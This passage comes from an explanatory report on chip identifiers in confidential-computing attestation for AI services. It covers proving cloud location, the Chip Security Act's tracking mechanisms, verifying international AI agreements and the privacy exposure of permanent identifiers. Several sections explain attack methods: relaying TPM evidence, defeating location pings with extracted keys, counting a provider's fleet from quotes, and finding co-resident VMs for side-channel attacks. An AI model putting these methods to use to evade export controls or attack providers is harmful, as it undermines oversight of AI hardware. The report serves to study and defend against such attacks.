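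If the lawyer's AI service runs on Google Cloud, she can look up the PPID without the provider's help. To check the label, she also needs the service's project and instance numbers. The tutorial's program gets these from a Google server that only the VM can reach, so she would have to ask the provider for them.

The sample record has no signature, so the customer relies on her secure connection to Google's storage when she downloads the file. A saved copy would not prove to anyone else that Google published it. In return, Google can correct or delete a record immediately. The program reports only that it found a record, so a customer who wants a recent one has to check the date herself.

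### Ownership endorsements

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an operator signs a statement that the platform with a given PIID belongs to a named owner, and anyone who trusts the signer can check the statement offline. In the draft standard by Bronk and colleagues, each endorsement covers exactly one platform and one owner, so a company with 10,000 servers has to sign 10,000 endorsements. The owner's name should normally be an internet domain the owner controls. The verifier compares the PIID in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence and, if they match exactly, adds the owner's name to its results.

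A cloud company or a provisioning service can sign on the owner's behalf. Under the draft, customers decide which signers to trust. A customer who trusts several signers should check that the right one signed, because the format lets any of them name any owner.

An endorsement has no field for location, so a match proves that a workload is in one of the provider's data centres only if the provider never endorses machines anywhere else. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that runs TEE services for blockchain trading, relies on this assumption when it describes a match as proof that the workload is on hardware the provider endorsed as running in one of its data centres.

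In the scheme Flashbots describes, the operator records the permanent registration identifier (PRID) of every processor it buys. A manifest signed by Intel links each server's PIID to the PRIDs of the processors inside. If a repair gives the server a new PIID, the operator can use the manifest to confirm that the processors are its own before it signs a new endorsement. Flashbots knew of no timetable for deployment when it described the scheme.

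### Linking the quote to a TPM

An endorsed server can still run a hostile hypervisor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that adds evidence from a TPM to address both the machine's origin and its host software. The cloud company certifies the endorsement keys of the TPMs in its servers, so a signature that traces back to one of those certificates identifies the hardware as the company's.

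It is difficult to show that the TPM and the processor are in the same machine. In what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, the attacker runs the VM on a server at home and combines that processor's genuine evidence with genuine TPM evidence from a server in a cloud data centre.

The full protocol is for physical servers on which a tenant installs its own hypervisor:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software into two of the TPM's registers. This software includes the hypervisor and a simulated TPM that serves the VM.
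2. The simulated TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers have the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half, which links the key to the cloud company's certificate.
3. The VM puts a hash of the same public key into its TDX quote.
4. The customer sends a nonce and receives a TDX quote and a quote from the simulated TPM. She checks both, confirms that the key matches the hash, and compares their measurements of the VM's software.

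The comparison in step 4 is possible because TDX's runtime registers and the simulated TPM's registers cover many of the same start-up components. The physical TPM's certificate identifies the machine. Matching register values don't, because two servers with the same software have the same values.

Another version is for ordinary cloud VMs, where the cloud company runs the hypervisor and the simulated TPM. Its guarantee is weaker because the customer has to trust the company to have linked the simulated TPM to the right machine.

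Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that any attack that succeeds against their protocol by controlling the host software would also succeed against an imaginary TEE that can attest its own location. So if a customer accepts the combined evidence, the VM and the TPM must be in the same machine.

The proof makes some large assumptions: that nobody can forge a hardware signature or physically tamper with the server, that the cloud company issues its certificates honestly, and that someone clears the sensitive keys from any hardware that leaves the building. It doesn't cover a thief with a copied PCK, who could forge a quote containing the hash of any TPM key.

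The practical design may also be vulnerable to an attacker at home who forwards all of the VM's TPM requests to a cloud server from the beginning. The VM would then put the hash of the cloud server's key into its own quote, and the hashes would match. The protocol therefore seems to depend on the approved software in the cloud refusing to serve a VM somewhere else. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots article, adds time limits that would make a long detour visible.

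The team ran each operation 500 times to measure the cost:

| Operation | Cloud VM | Physical server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| TDX quote | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparing the measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

Rezabek and colleagues report a total of about 0.6 seconds, which matches the cloud VM but not the physical server. The server could reduce its total to about 1.3 seconds by producing both quotes at the same time. Either delay is acceptable once per session but not for every prompt.

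Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud companies the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions. AMD machines can't use the current design because an AMD report has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's.

### Witnesses and operators' signatures

The Proof of Cloud alliance, whose name Flashbots also uses as a general term for evidence of this kind, relies on human witnesses. Someone confirms that the machine with a given identifier is in a particular facility, and others take that person's word for it. This requires no new hardware and can work even if the cloud company refuses to sign anything.

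A server in the rack could show a witness a quote that it fetched from a machine elsewhere. The witness should therefore choose the nonce and disconnect the server from the network before it answers. Even then, the witness knows only where the machine was on the day of the visit.

The four designs differ as follows:

| Design | Who vouches | What they vouch for | How fresh it is |
|---|---|---|---|
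| Google's registry | Google | The host with this PPID is in this region | As old as the date in the record, though Google can change the record at any time |
| Ownership endorsement | The operator or its agent | The platform with this PIID belongs to this owner | As old as the signature, which is valid for five years by default |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, for the TPM | This TPM is in one of its servers; the two quotes link the VM to it | New quotes for each challenge, but an older TPM certificate |
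| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | The machine is in this facility | As old as the last visit |

A large cloud company can also sign the evidence itself. Microsoft issues attestation tokens on Azure. Google signs certificates for the simulated TPMs in its VMs, and these certificates name the project and the instance. On AWS, Amazon designs the Nitro system and signs its evidence, so one signature identifies both the maker of the TEE and the operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider such evidence sufficient for a customer who has a contract with the cloud company. But each company uses its own format, and the Azure and Google evidence doesn't cover tenants who rent a physical server.

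### A machine that leaves the data centre

The sample endorsement in Bronk and colleagues' draft is valid from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. Five years is the default in Intel's software for generating endorsements. Suppose an employee steals the endorsed server after three months:

| Date | Event | Does the endorsement still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | The operator endorses the server's PIID | Yes |
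| 2 September 2026 | The employee takes the server home | Yes |
| October 2026 | The employee attaches a device to its memory | Yes, because the PIID stays the same |
| June 2027 | The operator signs new endorsements for the servers it still has | Yes, because the new ones don't cancel the old one |
| 2 June 2031 | The endorsement expires | No |

For 57 of the 60 months, the stolen server can pass as a machine in the operator's fleet. This gives the employee plenty of time to attack it physically and then offer it to customers who trust the operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge this gap and point out that the data centre's operator could itself remove the machine.

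A factory reset would end the problem early by giving the server a new PIID that no endorsement covers. Bronk and colleagues recommend one whenever a server changes owner. A reset protects customers from whoever buys a retired server, if the seller does it. A thief won't reset the server, and nobody else can do it remotely after the theft.

The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The operator can revoke the certificate of the key that signed it, but this also invalidates every other endorsement signed with that key. Bronk and colleagues therefore suggest separate certificate authorities for different fleets or batches. The operator could also publish a list of missing servers, which would protect only customers who check it.

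The simplest remedy is a shorter validity period. If the operator signed for 90 days at a time, a stolen server could pass for at most 90 days after its last renewal. A customer can get the same protection by refusing any endorsement that began more than 90 days ago, although she would then reject honest operators who use Intel's default. Renewal has to involve checking the rack, because a program that renews every server in the database will keep endorsing the stolen one until someone notices it is missing.

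The other designs have similar problems. Google can delete a registry entry as soon as it discovers a theft, but the entry remains until then. With Data Center Execution Assurance, a thief who takes the whole server also takes its TPM, so the two quotes still match until the cloud company revokes the TPM's certificate. If AMD processors had an equivalent of Intel's endorsements, it would have to rely entirely on expiry and revocation, because an owner can't reset a CHIP_ID.

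### Export controls and the Chip Security Act

Cloud companies usually want customers to know that they run a machine. A government trying to locate smuggled chips has a much harder task, because the people who have them want to hide them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by sending chips through other countries. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

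The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Its deadlines have become longer since lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. Legis1, a site that covers legislation, reports that the original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the main requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version allows one year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Legis1 also reports that the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0.

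By July, the Act was set to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that the Speaker of the House saw growing agreement on limiting chip exports (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 9 December, but The Business Times confirmed that the House's final version of the bill included it and expected Congress to pass the bill within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

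The Act doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms, and each would use identifiers differently:

- **Audits at the buyer's site.** An inspector compares the chips with an inventory. Printed serial numbers would let a smuggler leave empty casings in the rack, so it would be safer to make each chip sign a nonce while the inspector is there.
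- **Certification by a US company.** A company that keeps continuous control of the chips certifies periodically that it can account for all of them. The government relies on the company's records, and the identifiers help the company keep track.
- **Location checks by ping.** A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip needs a secret key to show that it sent the reply itself.
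- **Other mechanisms** that the Commerce Department approves.

A processor's PPID or CHIP_ID helps little with this, because the controlled product is usually the GPU, which the owner can move to another server. The GPU's own permanent identifier and key are more suitable.

NVIDIA already has some of the necessary software. In late 2025 it developed a program that estimates a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Customers decide whether to install it, so it can help honest companies manage their GPUs but won't find smuggled ones. NVIDIA has not publicly confirmed that it could meet the Act's requirements. Bill Foster, a House co-sponsor of the Act, says company representatives told him privately that it could, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they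 never put this in writing.

### How signal delay limits distance

A location check by ping depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The server measures the time between its challenge and the reply, and half of that time is the most the signal could have spent travelling one way:

`maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2`

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge over fibre and receives a valid reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away. A signal through the air could travel up to 300 km per millisecond, so the strict limit is 600 km. The chip could therefore be in much of peninsular Malaysia, but not in China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

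A slow reply is much less informative. A chip in the next room could take 30 milliseconds to reply because of a busy network, and that delay would only prove that the chip is within 4,500 km. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. A government would need a server fairly close to every large data centre, and it would have to decide how to treat chips that are where their owners say they are but have slow connections.

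The chip also has to answer quickly. Producing a TDX quote took 50 milliseconds in Rezabek and colleagues' cloud tests, long enough for a signal to travel 5,000 km through fibre and back. A hardware TPM's 550 milliseconds is long enough for 55,000 km each way, more than the Earth's circumference. Subtracting the expected processing time would be risky, because an attacker with a faster computer could use the time saved to answer from farther away.

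A better method separates the slow steps from the fast ones. The chip and the server first use the chip's key to agree on a secret. The server then sends a random value, and the chip replies almost immediately with a short answer that depends on both the value and the secret. The chip can sign a record of the exchange afterwards, without a time limit.

The time limit stops a relay, but not a copied key. Suppose a smuggler has moved a GPU to China and left an ordinary computer near the server in Singapore:

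| What the computer in Singapore does | Check of the identifier only | Check of a signed nonce | Signed exchange with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the GPU's identifier | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Forwards the challenge to the GPU in China | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the reply takes too long |
| Answers with a copy of the GPU's key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Delay is therefore good evidence of where a key is, but it is evidence of where the chip is only if nobody has extracted the key. A smuggler who owns the chip can attack it for as long as they like. But they would need to extract a key from each chip, since two replies under one identifier would be suspicious. This could deter someone from smuggling thousands of GPUs, even if extracting a single key is possible.

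A smuggler could more easily disconnect the chip from the internet so that it never replies. The government would then know that the chip is missing but not where it went. Broken chips and chips in isolated data centres don't reply either. How much the Act helps enforcement depends on how quickly someone investigates a chip that doesn't reply and whether the buyer can get more chips in the meantime.

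### The dispute over chip tracking

Supporters argue that the government can't enforce export controls if it doesn't know where chips are after they're sold. Dorsey (2026) makes this case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and says developers have already demonstrated delay-based location on NVIDIA H100s. Supporters also think tracking could increase legitimate trade, because the United States would have less reason to restrict sales to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia if it could tell whether the chips stayed there. In a June 2026 letter, some companies endorsed the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad.

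The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account of his talks with NVIDIA weakens the claim that they may be infeasible, at least for the market leader. The objection that they are new and untested is stronger, because a demonstration with cooperative owners gives little evidence of how the system would work against smugglers or how often it would flag honest buyers by mistake.

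Industry groups also worry about lost sales, since foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company or government. China's internet regulator raised this concern in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors or remote kill switches. A chip can answer a ping without either, but a buyer can't easily confirm what closed firmware does. Regular pings also give the server's operator information about the buyer, and a hostile government might worry about what a later firmware update could add.

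Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the opposite objection, that the bill is too weak. The March version calls for periodic audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could borrow chips for an announced visit. Making every chip sign a nonce would expose substitutes, but not original chips that are brought back for the visit and returned to the smuggler the next day. The Commerce Department could also choose an option other than audits.

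A chip's location is an imperfect proxy for what export controls are meant to prevent. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip would pass its location check. To find out who is using the chips, the government would need the data centre's customer records, which are separate from the chips' identifiers.

### Chip registries and international agreements

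A registry of AI chips would record who owns each one and where it is. It would need a permanent identifier for every chip, entered before the first sale, and a report each time someone sold, moved or destroyed the chip. An identifier that the owner can reset, like Intel's PIID, would be suitable only if the manufacturer linked the old value to the new one. But a cloud company needs to be able to reset the identifier, because that is its best way to stop a retired server from passing as one of its own.

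The registry would also have to be nearly complete to help a government find hidden chips. A customer can refuse any server that isn't on its approved list, but a government can't catch unregistered chips this way because their owners never ask for its approval. Chips sold before the registry opened would leave a large gap for years.

An international agreement on AI would raise the same problem between governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could verify compliance with rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. They divide this into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

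Identifiers would help mainly with declared chips. Inspectors could challenge all the chips in a declared data centre at once and count the different identifiers, so that a country couldn't present the same chips at two sites. They could repeat this later to check whether any chips had left. But the identifiers would not show what the chips were computing. For that, Baker and colleagues would need further security features in the chips, such as activity logs. Identifiers also would not reveal a secret data centre whose chips no inspector had ever challenged.

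A government is also a much more capable opponent than a smuggler. It could extract keys in a well-equipped laboratory or order a domestic manufacturer to certify false ones. Under an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to decide whether to trust NVIDIA's certificates, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for evidence built into chips. One of their research goals is a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches a published design.

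Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent forms of verification. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, either to intercept data travelling between chips or to measure physical signs such as power consumption. Inspectors could attach some of these devices to existing chips and wouldn't have to trust the chips' own reports. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, which could find a hidden data centre without relying on its hardware. They expect countries to be able to evade the technical methods until there is substantial further research, while the methods that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation.

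## Who is exposed by a permanent chip identifier?

Inspectors and customers can use a chip identifier because it stays the same, which also means anyone who has seen it once can recognise it later. This permanence caused a public dispute in 1999, when Intel put a serial number in a processor for home computers.

### The Pentium III serial number

Intel announced on 20 January 1999 that every Pentium III would have its own 96-bit number. Of those bits, 32 gave the type of processor and the other 64 were unique to the chip. Any program on the computer could read the number with a single instruction. Intel expected online shops to use it to confirm who a customer was, and companies to use it to keep track of their PCs.

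Privacy groups called for a boycott within a week, with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, Barry Steinhardt compared the number to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. Users could switch it off, but it came back on at every restart. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking* reports that within hours of the boycott, Intel promised software that would keep the number off by default. David Banisar, a lawyer at one of the groups, replied that websites could still require the number for entry. Three days later the organisers met Intel and, according to Tech Monitor, decided that the software did not resolve their concerns.

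The software also had a technical weakness, which Gladman (1999) described in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*. The software ran when Windows started, and Intel recommended that the PC's firmware leave the number on until then, so any installed program could arrange to run earlier in the start-up and read the number.

Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, argued that the number didn't even provide security. A website could not tell a real number from a forged one, so criminals would forge theirs and only honest users would lose privacy. He predicted that hackers would soon offer patches to randomise it. A signed quote prevents such forgery, but it also prevents a machine's owner from randomising the identifier to protect their privacy, though they can still withhold the quote.

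McCullagh reported in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (April 2000) that Intel's next processor would have no processor serial number. An unnamed Intel source told him the benefits did not outweigh "the bad rep". Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy groups had forced it, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). There was also little demand for the number. Microsoft had never used it and knew of no software company that had. Intel pointed instead to the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the forerunner of the Trusted Computing Group, whose TPM has its own long-lived key.

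The number contained nothing about the computer's owner, but it put privacy at risk because every website and program would see the same number, and the owner could not change it. The Register thought the number had never threatened anyone's privacy, but a shop that knew a customer's name could have compared records with a forum where she wrote under a pseudonym. Intel promised not to keep a master database of names, the South China Morning Post reported, but websites could have built one without Intel's help. A cookie carries less of this risk, because each website sets its own and the user can delete it.

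### A provider's chips expose the provider first

In an AI service, a permanent chip identifier exposes the provider more than any customer. The identifier in a quote belongs to a data-centre machine that thousands of customers may use in a day, whereas a home computer's serial number can identify its owner, who is usually also its user. The provider can't easily spot someone collecting identifiers, because every customer has a legitimate reason to request quotes.

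One thing outsiders can estimate is the number of machines. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Chip identifiers can serve as the marks. Suppose a customer collects quotes until she has seen 200 different chips, then does the same again a week later, and finds 20 chips in both samples. One in ten chips in the second sample had already appeared in the first. If the provider sends requests to machines at random, the first sample was therefore about a tenth of the fleet:

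`fleet size ≈ 200 × 200 / 20 = 2,000`

With a fleet of that size, each sample would take only about 210 connections. The estimate is rough, because chance alone could move the overlap from about 12 chips, which gives an estimate of about 3,300, to about 28, which gives about 1,400. With samples of 600 chips, which would take about 710 connections each, the estimate would usually fall between 1,800 and 2,250.

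On Intel hardware the result is the number of servers, but AMD's CHIP_ID identifies processors, and a server may have two. A competitor could then multiply the number of servers by the number of GPUs in each. Two thousand servers with eight GPUs each would have 16,000 GPUs, a good indication of how much work the provider can handle and what it spends on hardware.

Real services rarely choose machines at random, and the error depends on how they choose:

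| Situation | Overlap between samples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The service sends returning customers to machines they have used before | Too large | Too low |
| Some machines receive much more traffic than others | Too large | Too low |
| The customer can reach only one region, or one model's machines | Right for that group | Too low for the whole fleet |
| The two samples come from different regions | Too small | Too high |
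| The provider replaces or factory resets machines between the samples | Too small | Too high |

The errors can be large. If half of the 2,000 machines are so busy that they account for 180 of the 200 chips in each sample, the expected overlap rises to about 33 and the estimate falls to about 1,200. A provider controls the routing, so it could create such errors on purpose to hide its size. But the customer has still seen about 367 different chips, and routing can't inflate that count; only copied keys or, on Intel machines, factory resets could.

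### What else repeated quotes reveal

A single quote shows a machine's patch level. With an identifier, an observer can link quotes from the same chip over time and see how the provider maintains its machines. If a chip disappears from the quotes for three days and returns with new firmware, the provider probably took it down for an update. If it never returns, it may have failed. An attacker could list the machines that still lack a given fix and note how long the provider usually takes to apply one.

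Identifiers also reveal who shares hardware. If two AI companies that seem independent present the same chip identifiers, they probably rent from the same supplier, or one resells the other's service. An attacker can also rent confidential VMs from the cloud company that hosts an AI service and compare their PPIDs with the one in the service's quote. A match shows that both VMs are on the same server, which many side-channel attacks require. The attacker won't find a match if the service takes up the whole server, as one running a large model might. If the cloud company publishes a registry of its hosts, as Google does, the PPID can also be used to find the server's region.

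Manufacturers can collect information without requesting any quotes. Clients that request VCEK certificates from AMD do so by chip identifier, so AMD could see which machines they are checking and how often. Clients can avoid this by getting the certificates from a cache or from the provider.

### When an identifier exposes a user

The provider learns nothing new about its users from the identifiers in their receipts, because it already knows which machine handled each request. The risk comes from other people who see the receipts, such as auditors, courts, or the public if a user posts them online. Tsyrulnikov's receipt doesn't include the PPID, but a user who wants anyone to verify the receipt has to hand over the quote too.

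Whether the identifier links her sessions depends on the routing. Suppose a service has a million users and 2,000 servers, and always sends a user to the same server, which would be sensible because the server can reuse what it has already computed for a long conversation. About 500 users then share each server. If receipts published under two pseudonyms have the same PPID, the same person may have written both, and that person is one of about 500 users instead of a million. The time, the language or the choice of model could narrow this down further. Gladman warned of a similar risk in 1999, when he wrote that a serial number could connect the pseudonyms of people who rely on them to speak freely. With random routing, two receipts from one person are no more likely to share a server than two from strangers, so a match reveals nothing about the user.

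Removing the chip identifier would not fully solve the problem, because receipts from the same VM also have the same signing key. The customer can also identify herself by accident if she uses something like a username as the nonce, because anyone who later reads the token would see it. RFC 9711, the IETF standard that defines the UEID, warns against this, and a random nonce avoids it.

The exposure is much clearer when a machine is reserved for one customer. Suppose the lawyer's firm reserves a server and attaches a receipt to a public court filing. Anyone who reads the filing and has the quote can learn the server's PPID and connect it with the firm. If the firm later submits anonymous comments to a regulator, with a receipt to show how it used AI, the same PPID reveals who wrote them. Reserving the server leaves the firm with no other users to hide among, even though it may seem more private.

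### When the chip belongs to a person

Some AI services run on computers that belong to individuals. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project that runs models for other people on ordinary Macs. Darkbloom relies on Apple's device attestation, and on macOS rather than encrypted memory to stop the Mac's owner from accessing the data. If such a service passed a permanent identifier to its customers, they could recognise someone's home Mac for years. The hours when it answers might show when its owner is awake or away, and its network address could reveal roughly where the owner lives.

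A blockchain can make the exposure permanent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that software from the Automata project verifies Intel quotes on 11 blockchains. A program on a blockchain can check a raw quote only if someone submits it in a transaction, which everyone can read and nobody can delete. If a person runs an Intel server at home and uses two accounts under different names, the quotes from both accounts would contain the same PPID. A factory reset would give later quotes a new identifier, but the old quotes would stay on the blockchain.

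Employers can also tie an identifier to a person deliberately. Intel suggests that companies record which employee goes with each Unique Platform ID, so they can restrict each person to an approved PC. Intel seems to have learned from the Pentium III to add safeguards. Software needs administrator rights to read this ID, the PC's firmware can block access, and Intel recommends turning the feature off when nobody needs it, to prevent tracking. But an employee probably can't turn it off if the company manages the PC.

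Running a model on one's own phone or PC for private use doesn't create these risks, unless an app sends a quote or identifier to someone else.

### Warnings in the standards

RFC 9711 states that a UEID is "usually not privacy-preserving", because everyone who receives tokens from a device can tell that they came from the same device. For this reason, the IETF expects many tokens to leave it out. Where a token does include one, the standard gives three ways to reduce the risk:

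- The device gets its user's explicit permission, through a prompt or a licence agreement.
- Only one recipient ever uses the identifier, and only for one purpose.
- The device creates a separate identifier for each recipient, for example by hashing the recipient's proven identity together with the main UEID.

The first of these fits a phone better than a data centre, where the provider can agree to reveal its server's identifier but the customer is the one at risk if the identifier links their sessions. The second fails as soon as customers compare their quotes. The third prevents such comparisons, but only if nobody can guess the main UEID. A long random UEID is safe, but the standard also allows one based on a phone's IMEI. Eight of the IMEI's 14 digits identify the model, so someone who knows the model has only a million possibilities to try.

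The standard also warns that a semi-permanent SUEID is usually not private either, though it may be less of a problem than a UEID. The draft on ownership endorsements by Bronk and colleagues gives a similar warning about Intel's PIID, which observers can use to track a platform across attestations. An endorsement adds to the exposure because everyone who receives it learns who owns the platform. Someone who had collected PIIDs for months without knowing whose they were could then identify the owner. The draft advises operators to consider this before giving endorsements to people they don't trust, but customers need the endorsement because it names the owner.

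Bronk and colleagues note that a factory reset limits the tracking. It is a laborious way to protect privacy, because the operator then has to register and endorse the server again. An operator might reasonably reset a reserved server when it passes to a new customer, but not every week.

### When an identifier is personal data in the EU

In 1999 Gladman suggested that European data-protection law might make it illegal to use the Pentium III number in ways that undermined privacy. The current law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. That can include an identification number, even if it identifies someone only indirectly. Because the person has to be a human being, a company can't use the GDPR to object when customers count its servers.

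The closest precedent for a chip identifier is *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), a Court of Justice of the EU case that arose when German parts dealers asked the truck maker Scania for its vehicle identification numbers. Such a number identifies an object, as a CHIP_ID does, but a vehicle's registration certificate lists it with the holder's name and address. According to Matheson's *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, the Court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes so for someone who "reasonably has means" of linking it to a person. The same number can therefore be personal data for a garage that has seen the certificate but not for a parts dealer who has no way to find the owner.

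On 4 September 2025, the Court applied similar reasoning to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, removed their names and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may not be personal for a recipient if the pseudonyms really prevent that recipient from identifying the people who wrote the comments. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that a means of identification doesn't count as reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

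No EU court appears to have ruled on the identifier of a server chip. If judges followed these two cases, the results would probably be as follows:

| Identifier | Who has it | Personal data for them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server that thousands of users share | A customer | Probably not | It leads to a company's machine, not to a person |
| The same server, in a log next to a user's account | The provider | Probably | The log entry is about a known user |
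| A server reserved for a self-employed lawyer | The provider | Probably | The contract contains her name |
| The same reserved server, in an anonymous receipt | An outsider | Uncertain | It depends on whether the outsider could reasonably find out who reserved it |
| A Mac or home server that runs models for others | The company that pays its owner | Probably | The payment records identify the owner |
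| A work PC's Unique Platform ID | The employer | Probably | The employer has a list of who uses which PC |

An outsider who can't identify the lawyer today might be able to identify her later if she attaches a receipt from the same server to a court filing.

The Court also decided that the Board should have told people in advance that their comments would go to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters. That duty depended on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the comments. By the same logic, an AI provider that stores receipts with its users' accounts would have to tell the users if it planned to send the receipts to an auditor, even if it removed their names first.

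The definition of personal data may still change. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes the European Commission's proposed wording, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient might be able to. A customer who couldn't identify anyone from a chip identifier could then pass it on without the GDPR applying to her. The EU's data-protection authorities objected to the change. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but it still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

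## Can a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is?

A chip can prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is, and Intel had issued more than 2.5 billion keys for the purpose by 2016. The TDX servers that now run AI services don't use them. Operators also have simpler ways to hide a chip from their customers. An operator always knows its own machines, so the table shows who else can recognise the chip:

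| Method | What the customer learns about the chip | Who can recognise it, apart from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A checking service removes the identifier | The service accepted it | The service |
| All the operator's machines share a signing key | It belongs to this operator and has this patch level | Nobody, from the report alone |
| The owner resets the identifier | An identifier that lasts until the next reset | Every customer, between resets |
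| Each customer sees a different pseudonym | An identifier that no other customer receives | Each customer, but only across its own sessions |
| The chip makes a group signature | It is one of a large group of genuine chips | Nobody, unless its secret leaks |

### Checking services and fleet keys

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the first privacy design for TPMs, which relied on an intermediary called a Privacy CA. The TPM creates a new signing key and uses its permanent endorsement key to prove to the Privacy CA that it is genuine, and the Privacy CA certifies the new key. The verifier sees only the new certificate. But the Privacy CA takes part in every transaction, so it has to be constantly available and as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline. If it shares its records with the verifier, the verifier can identify the TPM.

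An attestation token can prove that an AI server's chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is, but only if the checking service leaves the chip's identifier out of the token. NVIDIA's tokens include the GPU's identifier (UEID), so they reveal which GPU it is.

AMD offers cloud companies a fleet key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which can sign reports in place of the VCEK. The VLEK's certificate identifies the cloud company but not the chip. AMD keeps a secret seed for each company, with a different seed for each product line, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). To set up a server, the company sends AMD the server's CHIP_ID and firmware version. AMD derives the key material from the seed, encrypts it so that only that chip can decrypt it, and sends it back.

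A report signed with the VLEK still contains the CHIP_ID unless the operator turns on a setting that replaces it with zeros. That setting does not hide the chip's identity if the report is signed with the VCEK, because a customer needs the VCEK certificate to check the signature, and the certificate contains the same identifier. Even without the certificate, anyone can calculate a few candidate public keys from the signature and the data it covers, and use them to link two reports from one chip.

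The software in a VM can choose which key signs its report, unless the hypervisor has disabled the VCEK for that VM. An AI company that rents its VMs could therefore sign reports with the VLEK for ordinary customers and with the VCEK for an auditor who needs to count processors.

The VLEK gives customers some evidence of who operates the machine, which a VCEK certificate does not. But a stolen VLEK does more damage than a stolen VCEK, because someone who extracts it from one server can sign as any of the company's machines of that product line and patch level, and customers can't respond by blocking a single chip. Each server receives the VLEK encrypted with a key derived from the chip's own secret, so an attacker who had extracted a chip's root secret, as Shen and Qin did on Milan, could probably decrypt the VLEK too.

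Intel doesn't appear to offer a fleet key for TDX, though the owner of an Intel server can still factory reset it.

### Direct Anonymous Attestation

RFC 9711 suggests giving each recipient a different identifier for the same chip. On current hardware, this would not hide which chip it is, because the certificate behind the quote would still identify it. To hide the chip, the signature itself has to be anonymous. A manufacturer could put the same signing key in every chip, but Camenisch points out that if somebody extracted and published that key, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fake ones.

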